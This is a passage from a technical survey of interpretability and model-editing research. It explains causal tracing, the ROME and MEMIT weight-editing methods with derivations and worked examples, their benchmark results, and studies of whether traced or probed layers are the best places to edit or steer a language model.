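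This does not prove that noise exaggerated the early site. In GPT-J, swaps gave sharper peaks than noise for addition and subtraction. Swaps also trace something narrower than noise does. The Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple are both landmarks, so the corrupted run still contains that shared information, and restoring an activation can only recover what distinguishes the two. This may explain part of the difference in height.

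Researchers still use both approaches. *Trust, but Don't Verify* uses the original noise level and ten samples per prompt on a 64-layer model. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find mathematical formulas, avoids noise because noise produces unnatural inputs. Instead, it inserts average activations or activations from altered formulas.

Natural activations can also produce unnatural combinations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for interventions that replace only some of a vector's numbers. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. The vectors (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside it, but replacing the second number of the first vector with that of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside. Causal tracing replaces a whole vector with a natural one, but the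 vectors around it are corrupted, so the combination can still be unnatural.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Vaidyanathan et al., 2026) showed that estimates from such interventions include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and inserted activations. Strong noise probably makes this problem worse, but weak noise leaves too little effect to measure.

### Probabilities or logits

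The choice of score matters too. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Lu and colleagues used this difference when tracing facts in mixture-of-experts models, for example comparing Virginia with Milan as the location of Virginia State Route 33.

Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers and compared the subject's last token with its middle tokens. With swaps, the last token's total was 4.33 times the middle tokens' total when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. This weakens the part of the hypothesis that singles out the last token.

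One likely reason is that probability exaggerates the strongest restorations. If only two answers were possible, raising the logit difference from −8 to −4 would add less than 2 points to the right answer's probability, while raising it from −4 to 0 would add 48 points.

### Ten layers at a time

The 6.6-point figure for the MLPs comes from restoring ten layers together, so it can't identify a single layer. Zhang and Nanda compared such joint restorations with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. With noise and the probability score, the joint peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced a weak peak at layer 15.

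Zhang and Nanda offer two explanations. Restoring several layers may prevent corrupted information from re-entering between them, or the layers may jointly do something that none can do alone. In both cases, the effect belongs to the whole window of restored layers, and Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers.

### Different wordings and different facts

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts, to try several wordings of the same fact on GPT-2 XL.

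| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so their clean activations are identical up to the end of the name. The move from layer 16 to layer 20 must therefore come from the words after the name or from chance in the noise, not from the fact being stored in a different place within the name. Benz and colleagues conclude that causal tracing may be unsuitable for locating a fact in a particular layer. They tried only a few facts, and most results fell in a similar region of the network, so their examples are compatible with a broad site in the middle layers.

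Larger samples also show variation between facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range they give for edits with ROME and MEMIT. Some of these peaks were at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. Whether the traced layer is the best one to edit is a separate question.

The decisive token also varies. Meng and colleagues found that when GPT-2 XL gave the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word was "Madame", so the model's answer may have come from the French title rather than from anything it had stored about her.

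Later work tends to treat facts as spread over several layers. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) give this as their reason for editing facts with MEMIT rather than the single-layer ROME.

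## How do ROME and MEMIT rewrite facts in the weights?

Causal tracing suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle-layer MLPs, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues tested this by trying to change a fact there. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters a single weight matrix so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, while its other facts stay the same. MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at once.

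### An MLP as a store of keys and values

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. The vector entering W is the key and the vector leaving it is the value, which are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value is what this layer adds about it. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600, so W contains about 10 million weights.

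W works as a memory if multiplying it by each stored key gives the matching value. If the keys are the columns of K and the values are the columns of V, this means WK = V. Since a key has 6,400 numbers, W can return arbitrary values exactly for at most 6,400 keys. A layer that stores more pairs can only satisfy WK ≈ V, with the smallest possible total squared error.

ROME needs only a summary of the keys that a trained model has stored, C = KKᵀ, which measures how strongly the keys are present in each direction. Nobody can list the stored keys and values, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys that the model produces while processing Wikipedia text. They sample from all tokens, not just names.

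### Deriving the update

Let k be the subject's key and v the value that would make the model give the new answer. ROME computes the matrix Ŵ that

minimises ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

The constraint makes the new matrix return the new value exactly, and the squared error keeps the disturbance to the stored pairs small. The solution takes four steps:

1. Assume that training has already made W the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs. It then satisfies WC = VKᵀ.
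2. Attach the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, a vector as long as v, and set the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero. This gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.
3. Subtract the first equation from the second to get (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.
4. Put this into Ŵk = v and solve for Λ, which gives Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The numerator of Λ is the new value minus the layer's current output, and the denominator is a single number. Every row of the weight change is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k, so the change has rank one. This is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

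The assumption in step 1 is doubtful because W was not trained to solve this problem. But the formula doesn't depend on it. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) replace V with WK, the values the layer currently returns, and derive the same update. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives another interpretation of the update. If the keys are normally distributed with covariance C, ROME's change is the rank-one change that adds the least variance to the layer's output while making the layer return v for k.

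The formula also shows how far an edit spreads. For any other key q, the output moves by

(Ŵ − W)q = (kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k) · (v − Wk)

The fraction in front is 1 for the edited key. A subject with a similar key also receives part of the edit, even if the operator doesn't intend it.

### A worked edit

Take keys and values with only two numbers. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let C = diag(4, 1), so that the stored keys are much more concentrated along the first axis than along the second. The subject's key is k = (1, 1) and the target value is v = (1, 3). The layer now returns (1, 1), so the gap is (0, 2). Then

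C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1)

(C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

Λ = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6)

The change Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6), so the new W has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6). Multiplying the new W by (1, 1) gives (1, 3), as required.

If C were the identity matrix, the same calculation would give a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 2). This matrix also returns (1, 3) for the edited key, but it gives different outputs for other keys.

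| Key | Value before the edit | After, with C = diag(4, 1) | After, with C = identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0), the common direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), the rare direction | (0, 1) | (0, 2.6) | (0, 2) |

Using the covariance reduces the change in the common direction's output from 1 to 0.4, but increases the change in the rare direction's output from 1 to 1.6. Weighting the squared errors by C gives a total disturbance of 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2 with the covariance, compared with 4 × 1² + 1² = 5 without it.

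### Choosing the key and the value

To get the key, ROME runs the model on short texts that end with the subject and records the vector entering W at the subject's last token. For GPT-2 XL this happens at layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect in causal tracing. The words before the subject affect the key, so ROME averages it over random openings that the model generates. The paper's main text gives the number of openings as 50, but its appendix gives 20. Removing the openings lowered the overall score on the main test from 89.2 to 86.1, while adding longer ones made almost no difference.

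Words after the subject can't affect the key, so "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle stands in the city of" produce the same key. This probably explains much of ROME's success with paraphrases. The released code used the averaged key in one part of the formula and an unaveraged one in another. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that this mismatch caused some models to collapse after a single edit.

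The value is harder to find. Because the key identifies only the subject, W returns the same value whether the prompt goes on to ask about the Space Needle's city or its height. The new value must therefore contain the new city without losing whatever else the layer contributes about the tower. ROME finds it by gradient descent. It replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z, keeps the weights fixed, and adjusts z for up to 20 steps to minimise

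average of −log P(new answer | opening + prompt) + KL divergence on "Space Needle is a"

The first term makes "Paris" probable after each random opening. The second penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that it still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

This protection is imperfect. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift and saw it less in the larger GPT-J.

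### CounterFact and its three scores

Earlier editing tests used zsRE, a set of questions with true answers. It tests for side effects with a question about a random unrelated fact, which an edit is unlikely to disturb. All the methods that Meng and colleagues tried scored between 23% and 25% on this test, about the same as the unedited model, so it could not distinguish precise edits from those with side effects.

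They therefore built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. In one record, the headquarters of Gazi University moves from Ankara to Glasgow. The record also contains two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten prompts about neighbours, here other organisations based in Ankara. Three scores measure the result:

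- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt.
- Generalization is the same share on the paraphrases.
- Specificity is the share of neighbour prompts on which the old answer, still correct there, is more probable than the new one.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, with one edit at a time. Constrained fine-tuning limits how much each weight can change, and MEND is a separate network trained to turn a gradient into a suitable weight change.

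| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new fact, but the model also applied it to many neighbouring subjects. Constrained fine-tuning reduced this spillover, but the model then often failed to give the new answer when the prompt was paraphrased. ROME generalized best and lost less than three points of specificity. The difference was larger on GPT-J, where specificity fell from 83.0% before editing to 10.3% with fine-tuning and 78.9% with ROME.

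Both fine-tuning methods also changed only W in a single layer, rather than retraining the whole model. The comparison may still understate how well fine-tuning can work. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute fine-tuning's poor reputation to training on each fact to completion before starting the next, and to tuning badly chosen parts of the model. They report that with ordinary mini-batches and a better location, it becomes a leading editing method. Each model in the table above received a single edit, so of these two problems, only the choice of location could affect the results.

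The scores are also lenient. An edit counts as a success if "Glasgow" becomes more probable than "Ankara", even if the model would write something else. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) instead requires the intended answer to be the model's top prediction. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes the specificity test harder by putting the edited statement before each neighbour prompt, since the model is more likely to repeat "Glasgow" in the wrong place when it is already in the prompt.

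In longer generated texts, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME to make medicine Pierre Curie's field credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit, whereas the model edited with MEND described Millikan as working in medicine too. Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models edited with 50 different facts. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from constrained fine-tuning, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it more fluent. The automatic fluency measure, which mainly detects repetition, had not shown this loss of fluency.

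### Edits work in one direction

ROME stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The key for the first fact comes from the name "The Space Needle", and the edit changes what W returns for that key. A prompt that mentions only Seattle never produces it.

*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) measured the problem, and later revisions of the paper cover newer models. In one example, the researchers edited a model to say that Paris is the capital of England, then asked it for the capital of England. In a second version of the test, they asked whether the capital of England is Paris, and the edited model was supposed to answer "yes". For comparison, they also gave an unedited model the new fact in its prompt, along with worked examples.

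| Model and method | Forward (%) | Reverse question (%) | Reverse yes-or-no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, MEMIT | 97.7 | 0.2 | 28.9 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, fact in the prompt | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B, ROME | 98.1 | 0.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B, MEMIT | 97.0 | 0.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen-3 8B, fact in the prompt | 97.7 | 48.2 | 74.2 |

The models can therefore often reverse a fact they have just read, but almost never one that an editor has written into W. The yes-or-no scores are higher, perhaps because that question names Paris, which activates the edited key. On LLaMA-3, most editing methods didn't make the wanted reverse answer any more probable.

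Ordinary training has the same weakness, known as the reversal curse. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) links it to how a model represents relations internally. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a more direct remedy for models that fill in masked words in any order, a method that installs keys from both sides of the same statement.

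### From one fact to a batch

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that repeating ROME works for about ten facts in GPT-J but that the results deteriorate by 32. Each new edit satisfies its own constraint exactly, at the expense of earlier ones. Their alternative, MEMIT, drops the exact constraint and puts old and new pairs into one least-squares problem:

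minimise Σ ‖Ŵk − v‖² over old pairs + Σ ‖Ŵk − v‖² over new pairs

The solution is W + Δ, with

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys. Each column of R is the difference between one new value and what W currently returns for its key. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by λ, which sets how much the old pairs count. For GPT-J the researchers use λ = 15,000, as if the layer had already stored 15,000 typical keys. Raising λ improves specificity and fluency but lowers efficacy and generalization.

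In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ = diag(4, 1) and the same single edit, the second row of Δ is about (0.22, 0.89). The new matrix maps the edited key to (1, 2.11), which is 56% of the way from (1, 1) to the target (1, 3). Δ has the same direction as ROME's update and is 56% as large. MEMIT stores each new fact less accurately in order to disturb the old ones less.

### Spreading the change over several layers

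MEMIT also divides the work among several MLPs, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be safer. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range where causal tracing gave the MLPs the largest role:

1. For each fact, find by gradient descent the vector that has to be added to the residual stream after layer 8, at the subject's last token, to make the model give the new answer. The stream plus this vector is the target.
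2. At layer 3, set each new value to the current output plus one sixth of the gap to the target, and apply the batch formula.
3. Run the model again, because the change has altered the input to later layers. Close one fifth of the remaining gap at layer 4, one quarter at layer 5, and so on, until layer 8 takes all that is left.

If every layer made exactly its intended change and nothing else changed, each would close a sixth of the original gap. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that layers miss their intended changes in practice, so a single pass often falls short of the overall target. There is also little reason to think equal shares are best. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) compared MEMIT's shares with values optimised directly for each layer, and found that the shares lose information and make edits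 more likely to fail. Even so, editing more layers improved all three scores in MEMIT's own tests.

Much of an edit's effect appears only in layers after the edited ones. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) measured how much each part of an edited model raises the score of the new answer. In one model with MEMIT edits in layers 13 to 17, the edited MLPs contributed only modestly more than usual, while attention in later layers contributed far more than for the original fact in the unedited model. ROME edits show the same pattern. This fits the idea that attention copies the recalled fact to the end of the prompt, but it suggests that an edited fact doesn't work quite like one learned in training.

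### Ten thousand edits

The table shows GPT-J after 10,000 CounterFact edits. Fluency is the repetition measure, which drops when a model repeats itself.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
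| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |

ROME's scores were about 50%, as expected from choosing randomly between the old and new answers, so the repeated edits had apparently destroyed the model's knowledge of both. MEND had almost no effect. MEMIT kept most of its edits and preserved the model's fluency, but specificity fell by about ten points. On the larger GPT-NeoX, MEMIT scored 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%.

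MEMIT also worked on true facts. On 10,000 zsRE questions, where only the model's top answer counts, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 26.4% to 96.7%, and to 89.7% on paraphrases. In a smaller demonstration, Meng and colleagues inserted the constellations of 289 stars into GPT-J, raising its accuracy on them from 53% to 86%. Some kinds of fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, were hard to edit with every method they tried.

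MEMIT is still a common reference point. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent all methods that locate a fact and then edit it. Later work has found serious damage that these scores don't capture, especially when edits are made one after another.

### One objective behind both methods

ROME and MEMIT look like different algorithms, but Gupta and colleagues show that both balance the same two aims. Preservation keeps the layer's output for old keys close to what it was, and memorization makes it return the new values for the new keys:

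ROME: minimise ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖² subject to Ŵk = v

MEMIT: minimise λ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

Here K₀ contains the old keys, and V₁ contains the new values. Either method can spread the change over several layers as a separate step. Gupta and colleagues compared MEMIT with a repaired version of ROME, editing one fact at a time in a single layer. On GPT-2 XL the results were nearly identical, with generalization of 97.9% for both methods and specificity of 75.3% and 75.2%. On Llama-2-7B, ROME generalized better (96.7% against 91.7%) and MEMIT was slightly more specific (82.8% against 80.8%).

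The exact constraint can also handle a batch. Gupta and colleagues derived the formula and call the method EMMET:

Δ = R (K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹ K₁ᵀC⁻¹

With one key, this reduces to ROME's update. EMMET performed much like MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000 edits, so ROME's limit of one fact does not come from its exact constraint. The exact constraint also didn't make the edits more accurate or less harmful to the model's other abilities. In practice the constraint isn't quite exact, because Gupta and colleagues add a small number to the diagonal of the matrix in brackets to keep its inverse stable.

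They also argue that returning exactly the right value for this key gains little, because the key is an average over random openings and only approximates the key that a real prompt produces.

### When keys drift or collide

The mismatch between stored and actual keys grows as more text precedes the subject. *EAMET* (2025) made 200 edits with MEMIT and then placed up to 200 tokens before each edited prompt. Efficacy fell from 84.8% to 66.5% on LLaMA2-7B, but by only about four points on Qwen2.5-7B. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) attributes the problem to MEMIT's openings, which start with stock words such as "The" or "Because" and have little bearing on the fact. It instead builds openings from the subject and the old and new answers, so that the new value must work in more distracting contexts.

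The depth of the edited layer may also matter. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), ROME edits in higher layers still worked on the prompts used to make them but much less well on rephrased ones, which the paper attributes to drift in the subject's key. A good key would stay the same when someone rephrases the subject and differ from the keys of other subjects, but *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) argues that a model's own activations cannot meet both requirements.

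Keys can also be too similar. Two facts about John Smith, such as his sport and his country of origin, share a key but need different values, and W can return only one value for each key. The least-squares solution is a compromise between them. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, gave MEMIT batches of facts that were all about John Smith. The success rate dropped sharply with two facts and fell below 50% with ten, while batch size had almost no effect when the facts were about different people.

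Their remedy is to search for one value that makes the model answer every prompt about the same subject correctly. With 100 facts about John Smith in Llama-3-8B, this raised efficacy from 38% to 71%. That is still below the 99% MEMIT reaches on 100 facts about different subjects, presumably because a single vector can hold only a limited number of new facts.

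## Does finding a fact or concept show where to change it?

ROME and MEMIT use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. This assumes that tracing shows which layer stores a fact, and that the best place to change a fact is the layer that stores it. The success of ROME's edits in the middle MLPs seemed to confirm the first assumption.

Hase and colleagues tested this argument one fact at a time. If it is right, editing a layer should work best for the facts that causal tracing locates there.

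### 652 facts and nine layers

They started with about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded the largest tracing effect at any token position. They then used ROME to insert the false answer at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 or 28. Layer 6 is ROME's default for GPT-J. They measured success with a rewrite score:

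rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

Here P is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises it from .02 to .90, the score is .88/.98 ≈ .90.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a strong effect there were slightly harder to edit. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

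The rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer except the last, layer 28. The failure at layer 28 therefore probably accounts for most of the variation that the choice of layer explains, and little variation was left for tracing to predict. The other scores varied more within each layer. In the table, the paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts, and the neighbourhood score measures how little the edit changes answers about similar subjects.

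| Score for ROME edits | Explained by layer (%) | Explained by tracing effect (%) | Explained by both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Paraphrase | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| Neighbourhood | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Average of the three | 62.0 | 0.3 | 62.9 |

On paraphrases, the choice of layer left over 70% of the variance in edit success unexplained, and the tracing effect explained only 2.4 percentage points of this remainder. So near-perfect rewrite scores alone don't account for the weak relationship between tracing effect and edit success.

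Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added only 0.2 points. This result addresses another possible objection, that every layer stores a little of every fact, so any edit changes part of it. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE questions, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

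The experiment shows that causal tracing is of almost no help in choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact. It doesn't prove that a fact's location is irrelevant to editing, because rewording the prompt can shift the traced layer, and this noise could hide a real link.

### Four other editing problems

Tracing restores a true answer, whereas the edits above insert a false one, so Hase and colleagues tried four problems that resemble tracing more closely. In one of their examples, an ordinary edit would make the model say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden instead of Spain.

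- Tracing reversal edits the model to give the answer it gave when noise obscured the university's name.
- Fact erasure makes "Spain" less probable.
- Fact amplification makes "Spain" more probable.
- Fact forcing adds noise to the name, as in tracing, and edits the weights so that the model answers "Spain" anyway.

The table shows the additional variance in the rewrite score, in percentage points, that the tracing effect explained beyond what the choice of layer explained. The fine-tuning results are for constrained fine-tuning.

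| Problem | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Tracing results were most clearly linked to edit success in fact forcing with fine-tuning. The choice of layer alone explained 63% to 70% of the variance there, and tracing results added about 3 percentage points. Fact amplification has the same target answer and differs only in using a clean prompt, so Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noise in the fact-forcing prompt. Fact forcing has little practical use because real prompts don't contain this kind of noise.

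For erasure, tracing added at most 0.3 points. This result is more surprising, because knowing where a model stores a fact should help most when the aim is to delete it.

### Do the averages still agree?

Tracing and editing do point to similar layers when researchers average over many facts, which is how Meng and colleagues compared them. Hase and colleagues accept this, but they found it better to ignore the individual fact's trace and always edit an MLP in the early to middle layers.

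This still supports the weaker claim that tracing can suggest a default region to edit for a whole model. It doesn't show that editing that region works because the facts are stored there. Early and middle layers may be good places to edit because many later layers remain to carry the new answer to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also used tracing to choose the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues note that a fact-by-fact test would be stronger evidence for that choice too.

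The best default layer to edit also depends on the measure of success. Hase and colleagues measured essence drift by checking how well the edited model still predicted its own pre-edit descriptions of the subject. Later layers generally did better on this measure, mostly the opposite of the trend for the other scores.

Friedman and Song used averaged results to choose which layers MEMIT should edit in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. They repeated the original tracing and freezing experiments, then tried MEMIT on eight bands of layers, using the same 1,000 CounterFact records for each. They chose layers 3 to 10, where freezing the MLPs and freezing attention differed most in effect. This is a reasonable way to set up an editor for a new model, but comparing bands over 1,000 facts can't show whether different facts need different layers. Friedman and Song list Hase and colleagues' finding as a limitation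 that their method inherits.

### Overriding a fact without touching it

Hase and colleagues offer another explanation for why edits work at so many layers. Information about a subject builds up in the residual stream over several layers, and a strong enough change at one layer may override it, whether that layer comes before or after where the model stores the fact. They summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream.

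An example from Benz and colleagues supports the idea. They applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL, multiplying the residual stream at each layer by the model's output matrix to see which next tokens rank highest at that point. For "Elon Musk was born in", a token related to South Africa first appeared in the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same layer as the old one. Causal tracing pointed to layer 7 for this fact, and an edit there gave similar results.

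Friedman and Song examined three MEMIT edits with a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates a model's MLPs with features that are easier to interpret. When they changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, new features appeared at the last token of the tower's name in layers 7 to 10, inside the edited band. The features that disappeared were concentrated at the words "in the" and at the end of the prompt in layers 15 to 25, where the unedited model computes the answer "Paris". Edits about the Taj Mahal and the Pentium II processor produced much the same pattern. This is consistent with the edit adding a new signal at the subject that outweighs the old answer downstream. The evidence is indirect, because the transcoder was built for the unedited model and describes the edited one less accurately.

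If overriding is the right explanation, the original argument's first premise, that tracing shows where a model carries a fact, may still be true, but the second premise, that this is the best place to change it, is false. The first premise also loses some support, because if edits succeed at almost any layer, success in the middle layers is weak evidence that the fact was there. An operator who wants to remove a fact can't assume that a successful edit has done so, since the old version may still be in the weights.

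### Where training works best

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, compared training at different locations in Llama-3.1-8B. They taught the model five kinds of material using low-rank adapters added to an early, middle or late quarter of its layers, or to all its layers.

For new facts, late adapters reached 52.1% accuracy on direct and paraphrased questions, compared with 32.4% for early ones. Late adapters also worked better when the facts had to be used in new ways, in this model and four others. For made-up words with familiar meanings, early adapters reached 97.2%, about 21 points more than late ones.

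The adapters learned facts better in late layers, whereas ROME and MEMIT edit early and middle layers. The comparison is loose, because the adapters learned from many example sentences and covered eight layers, while ROME rewrites one matrix using a formula. Ramnauth and Scassellati also did no tracing. Still, their results suggest that the best location depends on what the model has to learn and on the method used.

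Adapters in all layers scored 89.6% on new facts, far above adapters in any single region. But adapters in only the late layers were about 24 points better at leaving the new facts out where they didn't apply.

### The best layer for detecting and for steering

Operators who steer models often make a similar assumption when they choose the layer where a probe detects a concept most accurately. Inference-time intervention chooses attention heads the same way. Detection is a poor guide to choosing the steering vector, since the difference in mean activations steers better than the probe's weights.

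In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared detection and steering layer by layer in three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions and built steering vectors from differences in means. They scaled each vector to 12% of the activation's length, added it to one layer at a time, and had a separate classifier rate the emotion in the resulting text. Layer numbers in the table start from zero.

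| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | .45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | .55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | .36 |

The best layers for detection and steering were 7 to 10 layers apart in every model. But the correlations are positive, so probe accuracy does give some information about where steering works. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues had decided to count detection and steering as separate if the correlation was below .30 or the peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion.

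The 26-fold difference in Qwen, the paper's main result, overstates how much the choice of layer matters. It compares steering at four layers together, which raised the probability of joy by .549, with steering at layer 27 alone, which raised it by .021, no more than a random vector did. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by .152, about seven times as much as at layer 27. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so no later layer can build on the added vector. The probe had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering, so choosing the first layer where the probe was nearly at its best would have worked well in Qwen.

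Wang and colleagues think steering works best once the model has formed a stable representation of the emotion but before it has settled on a word. In Qwen, the logit lens first showed the emotion word among the top 50 candidates at layer 23, in the median case. They turned this idea into a formula:

effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

The first factor requires enough information to be present, and the second requires enough layers to remain. The formula identified the best layer exactly in Qwen and was off by one layer in Phi-4, but it was off by nine in MiniCPM. Even the successes are weak evidence for the formula because θ and τ were fitted separately to each model.

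They recommend steering at roughly 50% to 75% of the way through the network, because the best layers of all three models fell in or very near that range. Three models are a small sample for a general rule. Steering MiniCPM at four layers chosen by relative depth had no clear effect on joy, even though the method had worked in the other two models.

The number of steered layers also matters. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering with probe weights at a single layer, where the probes were close to their best, didn't change the model's behaviour. Probes on later layers showed that the effect faded within a few layers, which the researchers attribute to the model repairing itself. When they steered a range of layers with probe weights, the effect lasted to the output. Probe weights are a poor choice of vector, so they probably contributed to the failure at one layer.

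### Reading with the model's own output matrix

A trained probe can be accurate at layers where steering has no effect. Billa (2026) tested this in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, using Gemma-2-2B and prompts with a one-token answer, such as the next month in a list. A linear probe scored above 93% at every layer, including the first. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a probe can nearly always find a direction that separates two groups of examples, whether or not the model uses that direction.

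Billa instead measures how often the logit lens gives the right answer at each layer. The table shows how much steering raised the probability of the target answer at the layer selected using each method.

| Task | Best layer in hindsight | Chosen by logit lens | Chosen by trained probe |
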